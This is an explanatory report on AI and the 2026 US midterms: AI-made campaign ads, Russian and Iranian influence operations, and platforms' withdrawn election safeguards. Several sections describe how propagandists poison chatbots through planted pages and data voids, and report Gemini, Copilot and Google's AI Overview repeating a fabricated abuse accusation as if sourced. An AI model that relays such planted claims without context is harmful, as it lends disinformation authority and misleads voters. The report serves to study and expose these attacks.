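Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called the war room "an old playbook", and Meta already had its own Election Operations Center. But a social media company can remove a post that is spreading, while an AI company cannot take down copies already circulating on X or Facebook or monitor what people make with a rival's tool. Its staff can close the account of someone who makes a fake and may be able to fix the gap that person used.

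## How much AI-generated advertising did the campaigns themselves run?

Unlike the safeguard tests, counts of campaign advertising show what people actually made with AI. Researchers can compile these counts because campaigns pay to run their ads. The Wesleyan Media Project counted more than $137 million in spending on AI-made ads through October 11, as Rogelberg reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). After the election, the total was $187 million.

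Both totals include ads that use AI to draw a handshake as well as ads that put invented words in an opponent's mouth.

### How the project finds AI ads

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counts an ad if AI tools generated or enhanced any part of it. The project identifies these ads from disclaimers stating that they use AI and from reports by journalists or the ad-tracking company AdImpact. Its coders, who watch political ads and record what is in them, also flag images that look AI-made, and the team confirms each case before counting the ad.

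The list covers broadcast television, digital outlets and connected TV (programmes streamed to a television over the internet). A video that a campaign posts on X without paying to promote it adds nothing to the spending total, however many people watch it.

The dollar figures are AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent on airtime and online placement for each ad. They do not measure what the ads cost to make or how much money AI companies received. They include the full price of every airing, even if an ad has only two seconds of AI footage.

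The project says its count is almost certainly too low, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). No federal rule requires a label, and good AI images are hard to recognise. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) that the researchers can catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses. His example of an obvious one was an ad from the Maine governor's race in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash.

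Some uses of AI leave no visible trace in an ad. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83% of political professionals said they used AI at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Greenwood lists scripts and voiceovers among the uses. If the project could include every ad whose script was written or edited with a chatbot, the list might well cover most ads on air, and it would no longer reveal much about deception.

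### From $50,000 to $187 million

The project published its first count in May and updated it twice before the vote. The post-election figure comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item that credits the journalism institute Poynter.

| Count published | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with an AI label |
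|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | – | Under $50,000 | – | – | – |
| May 28, 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | – | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 83% | 31% |
| October 15 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 88% | 27% |
| November 12 | – | $187 million | 90% (possibly of spending) | – | – |

Part of the early growth reflects better searching. In May the coders had only just started, and the researchers found ads mainly through news reports and disclaimers. That probably also explains some of the fall in the labelled share, since searching for disclaimers finds labelled ads.

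But most of the growth looks real. Twenty of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April, and spending rose by about another $57 million between the September and October counts, after the coders had already started.

The comparison with 2024 is less precise, because the Wesleyan Media Project only introduced its AI tracking in May 2026 and may not have searched as thoroughly two years earlier. Deck puts the increase at more than 3,000 times, mainly because the starting figure was close to zero. Still, researchers are unlikely to have overlooked anything like $100 million of AI advertising in 2024. Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI and misinformation at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told CNS Maryland that AI-generated material generally did not look real enough then.

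AI ads nevertheless accounted for a small share of political ad spending. The $19.7 million in the May count was about 1% of the almost $2 billion that advertisers had spent on races for Congress and governor. The $80 million in the September count was less than 3% of the almost $3 billion spent on political ads by August 9, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*. In the two weeks to October 11, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone, according to the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). That was more than three times what the researchers had traced to AI ads in the whole cycle.

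### Why most of the ads were Republican

In the October count, Republican candidates and groups sponsored 81% of the ads and accounted for 88% of the spending. Democrats sponsored 12% of the ads, and independents and issue groups sponsored the rest.

Deck writes that 90% "of the ads" came from Republican-affiliated groups by the end, but that figure is more likely their share of the spending. About 178 of the 220 ads in the October count were Republican. Reaching 90% of ads would have required the researchers to add about 200 more within a month, all Republican. Reaching 90% of spending would have required about 95% of the additional $50 million to come from Republican sponsors, which is high but believable.

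Republicans also spent more on advertising overall, but not nearly enough more to explain the gap. They accounted for about 58% of Senate advertising in the two weeks to October 11.

The researchers may also find Republican AI ads more easily. A lifelike fake of an opponent attracts press coverage and a generated crowd scene does not, so the count would miss more Democratic ads if Democrats used AI mostly for backgrounds. That may exaggerate the split, but other evidence suggests it is real. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats, with few exceptions, were not using AI in ads at all. Many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their jobs, and the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude. The consultants' survey also found that more Republicans than Democrats used AI daily.

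Travis Ridout, another of the Wesleyan project's directors, attributes the difference to the parties' voters. He told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt a technology that might offend their own side, and that Republican voters are more likely to be neutral or favourable towards AI ads because leaders such as Trump have backed the industry. This is plausible, although Republican support for the industry has limits. In a Gallup poll, 63% of Republicans opposed a data centre being built in their area.

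### What the ads showed

In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video of James Talarico, the Texas Democrat, apparently reading out his old tweets. The tweets were real and about five years old, according to CNS Maryland. The video used AI to imitate his face and voice and to show him admiring the tweets in remarks he never made. The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in small, faint type in a bottom corner.

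Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, went further in an ad released shortly before September 9. In it, an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a monologue about God and gender. Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated. Walker reports more exactly that the ad stitched together Talarico's real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, changing some of the wording and removing some of the context. Neither mentions a label identifying the ad as AI-generated.

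The ad against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, depicts events that never happened. In it, he plays a board game with two people in keffiyehs, the checkered Arab scarves, and laughs at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The ad also shows a fabricated family photograph of El-Sayed, who is Muslim, with four women in head-to-toe veils. A voiceover says that the destruction of Israel and the West is "a mission" for "them". The ad carried a label saying it was created "in whole or in part" with AI, according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026).

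The sponsor was Front Line Action, a political action committee aligned with the Republican senator Ted Cruz. Its federal filing lists $80,000 for media and $12,187.50 for production against El-Sayed, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). The filing does not name an ad, but if the money went to this one, production cost less than a sixth as much as distribution.

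A fourth ad, from the Republican group Senate Leadership Fund, had no AI label, though its central scene was obviously a joke. It showed Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, having beauty treatments at a salon to cover up his "ugly record". Ossoff demanded the ad's removal.

### Which ads count as disinformation

An ad is disinformation only if it is knowingly false or misleading. Anyone who commissions a fake video of an opponent knows that the scene never took place, so the question is usually whether the ad would make viewers believe something untrue about what the candidate said or did.

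By that test, illustration is harmless. A campaign that generates a handshake instead of buying stock footage of one deceives nobody about anything that matters. Most open satire is harmless too. Walker describes the videos that helped Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles as cartoonish and working more like memes than deepfakes. Fans made many of them, and Pratt shared them, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. The salon ad is probably harmless satire as well, since it acts out a pun and few viewers would believe that Ossoff had really spent the day at a salon. Anyone who did believe it would be misled about something trivial.

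Real words in a synthetic voice are harder to classify. If the Senate committee's video had contained only Talarico's tweets, it would have been mildly misleading, since it falsely suggested that he had recently read them on camera, and the label partly corrects that. The added remarks are worse. They attribute to him current feelings about the tweets that he had not expressed, which makes them disinformation. A viewer who missed the faint label could not tell which sentences were his.

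Paxton's ad is more clearly misleading. Showing someone speaking an altered version of their words gives viewers a false record of what they said, even if the gist is fair. Viewers have room to doubt a paraphrase when an attack ad's narrator reads it, but not when a lifelike video shows the opponent saying it.

Invented statements and events are the clearest cases of disinformation. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads mocking Talarico over several days. PolitiFact reports that in one, he appears to proclaim that Jesus "was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. The line could pass as real because the figure is lifelike and Talarico's actual statements about religion were already controversial, though the group could say the scene is too absurd to believe. The same defence could apply to the cards in the El-Sayed ad, but it is much weaker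 for the family photograph, which contains no joke and looks like evidence of how he lives. Both ads are disinformation under the definition used here.

A label therefore does not show whether an ad is deceptive. The El-Sayed ad was deceptive despite its label, and the salon ad was mostly not deceptive even though it had no label. One problem is that the label does not say how AI was used. A statement that an ad was made "in whole or in part" with AI would also be true of an ad that used AI only to brighten the sky, and it does not tell viewers that the family in the photograph does not exist.

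Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy draw a similar line between deceptive deepfakes and "political slopaganda", AI material that makes its artificial origin apparent, EconoTimes reports. Their distinction depends on whether viewers can tell that AI made the ad, but the definition of disinformation depends on what viewers believe about the candidate. Someone may recognise that the board game is computer-made and still assume that the ad re-enacts something El-Sayed did.

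The Wesleyan Media Project did not divide its September list into deceptive and harmless ads, so the $137 million cannot be divided that way either. For the reasons above, the 73% of ads without a label in October is no substitute. Several of the best-known ads were disinformation, but the count does not show how many others were.

### The case for the ads, and the answer to it

Election deadlines are tight, and Greenwood reports that better tools have made AI attractive to people who have to produce ads quickly. AI also lets a campaign show an opponent with someone when it has no footage of the two together. Republican advertisers used it to place opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

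Sponsors accused of deception tend to say their ads are satire. New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by the Republican campaign for governor, alleging that it lacked the required label, and the Republican replied that it was satire. This defence has some merit. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the New York University centre, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI parodies continue a centuries-old tradition of political satire. He thought the new elements were the scale and speed of production and the realism of parodies that are still obviously fake.

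Critics reply that these ads can do harm even when viewers get the joke. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even if they know the ad is synthetic. Ridout said that, whatever viewers believe, the targeted candidates may spend their time rebutting fakes instead of explaining their policies. Talarico, who said he had tried to ban political deepfakes through legislation, responded to Paxton's ad by saying, "They are lying about a candidate in this race."

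Voters mostly agree with the critics when pollsters ask them in the abstract. The consultants' association's foundation surveyed 1,568 likely voters in September, and 95% said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. According to Greenwood, 84% also rejected using AI to generate a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate, and eNCA reports that 73% rejected any AI-generated images or video in campaign ads. The consultants' trade body published these results even though consultants have a commercial interest in using the tools. Voters' disapproval may not protect them from being influenced.

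The remaining defence is that an ad only repeats what the opponent really said. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said Paxton would probably have done better to let the quotes "speak for themselves". An advertiser with a damaging recording can play it. The Senate committee had a slightly better excuse because it was quoting tweets and had no recording to play, but it could have shown the tweets on screen and had a narrator read them.

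## How did foreign governments use AI against the midterms?

Foreign governments hide their role in AI disinformation, so public knowledge of Russian, Iranian or Chinese activity in 2026 depends on someone tracing it to its source. The evidence is strongest for Russia. Researchers tied two Russian networks to deepfakes on X, including the video that falsely accused James Talarico of assaulting a student. OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation, but it was mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. For China, the public has only brief descriptions from people who had seen intelligence.

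### How investigators trace an operation to a state

Investigators usually begin by showing that a set of accounts belongs together, for example because the accounts post the same clip within minutes of each other. They then compare the set with known networks, and finally look for evidence connecting the network to a government, such as payments, staff or leaked documents. Researchers can be almost certain which network made a video but much less certain who ordered it, because the posts are public and evidence of a government's role is often secret.

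Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, concluded that a Russian network called Storm-1516 had probably made the Talarico video and another about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The videos resembled the network's 2024 clips, and the accounts that shared them had also shared its earlier material, as MPR News reported in *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The sharing history is stronger evidence than the resemblance, because anyone can imitate a video's style, but an impostor would also have needed accounts with a record of spreading Storm-1516's fakes.

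AI companies can also trace operators by what they type into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, describes the Iranian operation and a Russian one in Latin America. The Russian operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI saw signs that the Russian operation was connected to a successor of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations but did not attribute it to a specific group. Huo writes that the Russians sometimes took credit, in reports to their superiors, for events they had not caused.

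The attributions for 2026 vary a good deal in strength:

| Activity | Likely source | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake celebrities on X | Matryoshka, a pro-Russian bot network | Fairly good for the network, thinner for who directs it |
| Videos about Talarico and Brown | Storm-1516 | Strong for the network, which researchers link to Russian military intelligence |
| Articles by invented reporters | Operators in Iran | Good for the country, but the client is unknown |
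| Efforts in selected races | China | Outsiders cannot check it |

### The deepfake celebrities

In early September, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher seemed to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza reports that the clips appeared on X under the logos of real news outlets. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) describes videos branded as coming from the New York Times or ABC News. Some claimed that celebrities were taking money to support the Democrats, and some carried a hashtag calling all Democrats criminals.

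Bot Blocker attributed the clips to Matryoshka. Gordon's article mentions Storm-1516 as an example of a source of such material before it names Matryoshka, but researchers treat the two as separate networks. Their methods also differ. Matryoshka's celebrity clips relied on the credibility of famous people and news organisations, while the Talarico video used an unknown supposed witness.

According to Meduza's article, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes described a classified report that said Moscow was using AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in individual candidates and the elections. Meduza's headline goes further and says that US intelligence blamed Russia for the celebrity clips. *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026) reports that the two lawmakers were limited in what they could reveal because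 the briefing was classified. Their account makes a Russian origin for the clips more likely, but the link to these particular videos comes from Bot Blocker.

Both men are Democrats, but they had requested the briefing from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence in a Republican administration, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate Russian attacks on Democrats. They reported better access to information under Clayton, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*. They also did not describe every threat as severe, and Himes said there was no sign that any country was able or intended to tamper with votes, according to Matishak (2026) in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*.

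The celebrity clips probably reached far fewer people than their view counts suggest. Bloomberg found that posts by Russian bots on X showed tens or hundreds of thousands of views, inflated by fake engagement. According to Meduza's summary, a clip could gain up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. Genuine sharing would not produce that pattern. The fake views may still have been useful, because a high count can make an obscure story look popular and may impress whoever is paying for the operation.

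Matryoshka's clips were one early sign of Russian interest, and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, reported another on September 21. Its *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* described an operation that used fake accounts and manipulated media against candidates in the US and Germany. Graphika also investigated the Talarico video a month later.

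### The reporters Iran invented

The operators of the Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT to polish the seven invented journalists' articles and write their pitches to editors. One of the seven was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly a freelance writer. Mina reported in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026) that a small Florida newspaper published an opinion column under Hoskins's name that warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. Similar articles appeared on Daily Kos, a progressive American website, and in the British-based Middle East Monitor. Huo reports that NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists in Middle East Monitor.

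Ahmed calls the nearly 100 articles "fabricated news stories", but the other accounts describe articles about international affairs, at least some of them opinion pieces, published under false names. The documented deception concerns who wrote the articles, not whether the events in them were invented, though some may also have contained falsehoods. The false names still matter because readers would judge an argument against a war with Iran differently if they knew that people working in Iran had invented its supposed American author.

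The Daily Kos pieces ran in a community section where anyone can sign up and post without prior review, whereas getting a column into a newspaper normally means convincing an editor. Linvill told Huo that AI helped the operators write in a way that seemed authentic to legitimate outlets, something a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier.

The operation's connection to the midterms is weaker than the timing of OpenAI's announcement suggests. The earliest article dates from July 2025, and the operation dealt mainly with the war and less with American politics. OpenAI also does not say that the Iranian government ran it. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran and mostly used Persian prompts, but the activity looked like a commercial firm's campaign for a client. OpenAI could not identify the firm, and the client could be a government or someone else.

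Nobody has published how many people read the articles, but OpenAI found that operations that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts. In one example, operatives in the Russian operation in Latin America said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

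That success depended mostly on deceiving people in Peru rather than on AI. Gordon writes that the Kremlin no longer needs a "troll factory" because most of its bots are now AI chatbots. This may be true of low-effort social media posts, but OpenAI's evidence shows that the old methods were still in use. The Latin American operation recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and AI-generated fakes were only a minority of its work.

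### What intelligence sources said about China and AI

Himes said that China was again making targeted efforts to influence the election, and he also named Iran and North Korea. A person familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that the Chinese attempts focused on specific races relevant to US policy towards China. Neither identified a race, a candidate or an AI-made post, so there is no way to estimate how many voters the Chinese efforts reached or whether AI made much difference to those efforts. A campaign confined to a few districts could matter there and still be hard for outside researchers to spot. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy told Drozdiak that China opposed disinformation for political purposes.

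Drozdiak's sources said foreign campaigns were already targeting American voters, but it was still unclear whether any of them used chatbots for planning, as operations elsewhere had.

Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thought Russia's record in Europe was reason enough to expect foreign governments to use AI against the midterms. "Why wouldn't they be doing the same in the US?" she asked. In September, Anthropic said it had closed accounts that used Claude to make content for Russian state media. Some of this content amplified invented claims about Moldova's president before that country's 2025 election. Siskind's inference is reasonable, since the same governments had access to the same tools and an obvious interest in American policy, but it is still a prediction about what they would do.

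Five days after Drozdiak's article, a Russian network used what was probably a deepfake video against Talarico, a midterm candidate. The video was not evidence that anybody had used a chatbot to choose him, plan the release or find an audience, so the doubt about those methods remained.

### The Talarico video from release to debunking

Storm-1516 specialises in videos of fake whistleblowers who claim to have witnessed misconduct. In 2024 it spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and the Democratic candidate for vice president. Investigators have also accused it of interfering in elections in other countries, including Germany, Hungary and France, according to Meduza.

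In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill explains how the network spreads a story through a process called narrative laundering. The Russians invent the story and put it online. They then use social media influencers, much as an advertiser would, to introduce it to communities that are likely to want to believe it. If the story catches on, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from, and removing the original post then does little good.

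*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Republicans, describes the attack on Talarico in detail. In September, someone opened an X account using a real man's name and photograph. About a month later, on October 20, the account posted a video in which a man speaking to the camera claimed that Talarico had been his sixth-grade English teacher in San Antonio and had assaulted him in 2012.

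Shalev writes that fifteen bots shared the video at once and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. This follows the pattern Linvill describes, although the owner of the larger account may not have known the video was Russian.

Published figures for its audience range from more than 500,000 views on October 21 to more than 1.3 million for a single post. The Council on Foreign Relations gives more than 850,000 in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) cites the New York Times for a figure close to a million. These numbers may refer to different posts as well as different times, so they can't be added together. View counts can also exceed the number of people reached, since one person can see a post several times and bots can inflate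 the count. Bloomberg's finding about fake views concerned other Russian posts, but it is a reason to treat all these totals as upper limits.

The video was quickly debunked. On October 21, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the man whose name the account had used said he was not the person in the video. San Antonio police had no report of the alleged assault, according to Shalev. Also on October 21, Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516 with high confidence. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating, according to Ravitch's *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (2026).

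Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, concluded that the video was likely AI-generated. Analysts can rarely be certain about this, but the video would have been just as fraudulent if Storm-1516 had hired an actor, because the account had stolen a real man's identity and he denied being the speaker.

X took down the first posts and suspended the users responsible. MPR News reported that copies were still online a week after the release, some with hundreds of shares. A Talarico spokesman blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories" for the attack.

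The video about Sherrod Brown shows that such an operation can require little AI. It imitated a newscast and used pictures of his former staff. One of them, Haya Akbik, had been an intern for Brown several years earlier, and said the claims the video attributed to her were "completely made up". Farid found signs of AI in this video too but called it a "fairly low-tech fake". YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that the network targeted three Democratic Senate candidates.

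Voters had to rely on companies, academics and journalists to learn where the Talarico video came from. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had publicly identified Russian fakes in past elections, did not respond to questions about the October videos. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, found no statement by CISA, the FBI or the director of national intelligence naming Russia by the night before the vote. The silence followed a year of cuts to federal monitoring. The lack of an official statement does not weaken Graphika's evidence, but one could have reached people who distrust a private analyst and drawn on intelligence that Graphika does not have.

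### Why a chatbot's answer may be more credible than a post

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard. In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly" and can lack essential context.

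The wording of the question partly explains the failure. A video accusing Talarico existed by then, so a tool that looked only for an accusation would have found one. A useful answer would have added that the accuser was anonymous or unverified and that no reliable source supported him, because describing the rumour without this context lends it support.

Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, sees the episode as a new version of an old Russian method. Influence operations do best when they place their material in a channel people already trust. In 2016 Russia used a false persona to place articles on independent websites, in 2020 it recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and in 2024 it secretly paid American influencers. Each time, it used an audience and a reputation that someone else had built. Brandt argues that a chatbot can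 now serve the same purpose by giving Russian content "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

The argument that chatbots lend authority to false claims is persuasive. Someone who sees an accusation on X can see from the account that it is only a month old. A chatbot repeats the accusation in the same calm prose it uses for a recipe or a tax rule, and the user has probably found the chatbot reliable before. The user has also asked for the information and may be trying to check the post, in which case the chatbot wrongly confirms it.

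The evidence is weak for Brandt's further claim that this helps the content reach a much broader audience than any meme on social media could. NewsGuard's test shows what the tools answered when researchers asked, but not how many voters asked the same thing. Most people who would think to ask whether Talarico had faced such an accusation had probably heard the rumour already, so the chatbot would mainly have made it more believable to them. AI Overview is a partial exception, because it can appear when someone has only typed a search.

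Other tests were more favourable to chatbots. In the summer, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot caught the false premise. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, 2026).

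The Talarico claim was harder because it was new. Fact-checks of the video were just starting to appear on the morning of October 21, whereas Russia had shelled the monastery weeks before the NPR test.

### How false stories get into chatbots

A chatbot can pick up a false story from its training data or from a web search. Developers train the underlying model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and a claim repeated across many sites may influence what the model learns. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and write an answer from some of the pages they find. Training takes months, so the tools that repeated an accusation less than a day old almost certainly found it through a search.

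Someone who wants to exploit this can publish the same story on several sites, using the words people are likely to type. If reliable outlets have written nothing about it, a gap researchers call a data void, the planted pages are the best match for the question. Search engines have struggled with data voids for years, and Brandt notes that they returned Kremlin propaganda on such topics in the previous decade. A search engine at least lists sources the user can judge, while a chatbot may combine them into one answer in which a dubious source is hard to notice.

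Copyright disputes can widen the gap. Drozdiak reports that many mainstream media companies block AI companies from collecting their pages, which makes propaganda more prominent in AI results. A chatbot may therefore have access to a false story but not to a newspaper's correction of it. The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that assesses news sites, also found that chatbots sometimes draw directly on state-owned media, especially when there is little other information on a topic.

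At least some Russian actors have done this deliberately. CASM Technology, a company that studies online information, found that they had targeted chatbots in preference to ordinary search engines, according to a July report from the British think tank Demos. The chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six. That rate is much higher than the NPR test suggests, but the two tests used different questions, and neither measures how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. The leaked Russian plans for Wikipedia-style sites, which Baker and Bengani described, had the same aim.

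There is less reason to think that Storm-1516 made the Talarico video with chatbots in mind. Brandt says it is not clear that the network was targeting chatbots, and it may just have benefited from the way they work. A network that floods the web with material to deceive people also leaves that material for chatbots to find, whether or not it intends to.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, studied the problem, which it called "algorithmic poisoning". Its analyst Isabel Linzer and the political scientist Lia Merivaki presented the research at a Georgetown University meeting just before the election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) says their work points to a need for closer coordination between election offices, AI companies and civil society groups. Linzer emphasised how poorly AI companies and election officials communicate.

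Better communication would help most with false claims about voting. If a rumour spreads that a county has closed its polling places, the county's election office can publish a correction at once and tell the AI companies where to find it. An invented accusation against a candidate is harder to counter because no office can immediately disprove it. For those cases, Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when information is limited or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. A chatbot could give this warning without determining whether the accusation was true.

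### How many voters ask AI about elections

Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Pew published the figure on October 23, three days after the Talarico video appeared. About half of adults use chatbots, so most users apparently did not ask them about the election. But 8% is more than 20 million people, and a small fraction of a state's voters can decide a Senate race.

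The figure probably leaves out some people who got election information from AI, because someone who reads an AI Overview after a Google search may not think of that as using a chatbot. The omission matters because AI summaries did worse than chatbots in the NPR test, and AI Overview was among the tools that repeated the claim about Talarico.

Jonathan Nagler, who co-directs New York University's Center for Social Media, AI and Politics, analysed questions that people had put to Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% were political, depending on the data. In most of these, people asked for facts, such as the date of an election, and in far fewer they asked for a judgement, such as whom to vote for. The ChatGPT conversations came from people who had donated their data, so they may not represent users in general.

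Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton University, found that answers to most factual questions about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate 92% to 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish, as in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test. Election offices publish official information on these questions, so a foreign operation would have to compete with their websites.

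## Which election protections did platforms and the government withdraw?

The fake accusation against James Talarico spread on X, which had cut half of its election integrity team three years earlier. The federal centre that had helped expose Russian deepfakes in 2024 no longer existed as a separate body. Both facts support the experts' claim that voters had lost protections from earlier elections. But the claim fits some platforms much better than others, and most of the platforms' cuts came before the 2024 election.

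### What each platform changed

Most of the dates come from Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a University of Pittsburgh timeline that runs from 2020 to January 2026 and covers every platform below except Snapchat.

| Platform | Protections in 2020–2022 | Cut or loosened by autumn 2026 | Kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Outside fact-checkers, labels on posts about voting, no new political ads in the last week of the 2020 campaign | US fact-checking, automated filters, election staff, a research tool | Labels on AI-made posts, AI disclosure in political ads |
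| X | Labels on synthetic media and premature claims of victory, no political ads | Removal of claims that fraud decided the 2020 election, most staff, the ad ban | Crowd-sourced notes, including on images |
| YouTube | Fact-check panels, removal of claims that fraud decided the 2020 election | The rule on 2020 fraud claims, bans on some creators, policy staff | AI disclosure in political ads, a public ad archive |
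| TikTok | Fact-checking partners, a ban on manipulated media, no political ads | No major cut in Pitt Cyber's timeline | AI labels, crowd-sourced "Footnotes", an election centre |
| Snapchat | No comprehensive rules on false voting claims in 2020 | – | – |

Meta made its biggest change in January 2025, when it ended fact-checking in the United States. The programme began in 2016 and worked with more than 90 independent organisations, according to an August letter to the company from Congressman Kevin Mullin (2026) and 18 other Democrats. Under the programme, Meta removed or down-ranked posts that fact-checkers flagged. It kept similar partnerships in other countries, so the 2026 midterms were the first national election in a decade in which American users had less of this protection than users abroad.

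Meta began cutting its election protections years before the 2026 midterms. In November 2022 it changed its advertising policy to allow claims that the 2020 election was stolen. In June 2023 a Senate committee reported that the company had laid off 80% of the staff who worked on election issues. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading.

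In January 2022, nine months before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter stopped removing claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Musk made the largest changes. Under him, the company, now called X, cut 15% of its trust and safety team days before the 2022 midterms and half of its election integrity team in September 2023. It also lifted its ban on political ads. X still had a written policy against election misinformation, but it had far fewer people to enforce it.

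In December 2020, YouTube began removing claims that fraud had decided that year's election. It stopped in June 2023. According to a Senate committee letter from the same month, layoffs had left the company with only one global policy lead for misinformation. In September 2025, YouTube said it would allow the return of creators it had banned under its old election and COVID-19 rules.

TikTok is the main exception. It has never allowed political ads, and in 2023 it added labels and disclosure rules for AI-made material. Its midterm plan included a "mission control" centre, extra monitoring for misleading AI content and stronger security for elected officials' accounts (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok outlines US election preparations*). The plan is a set of promises, and the midterms were the first big test for TikTok's new US-based owners.

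Snapchat had few election protections to withdraw. A review of platform policies before the 2020 election ranked it below YouTube and found that it had no comprehensive rules on voting procedures, incitement to voter fraud or attempts to delegitimise the result, according to techyes' *Youtube 2020 election misinformation report long fuse*.

Most of these cuts came before the 2024 election, which passed without the predicted upheaval, so they are a weak reason to expect much worse in 2026. The main new risk from the platforms in 2026 was therefore Meta's decision to stop using fact-checkers, though everyone also faced better fakes. Rules about AI itself mostly became stricter over the same years.

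### What the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found

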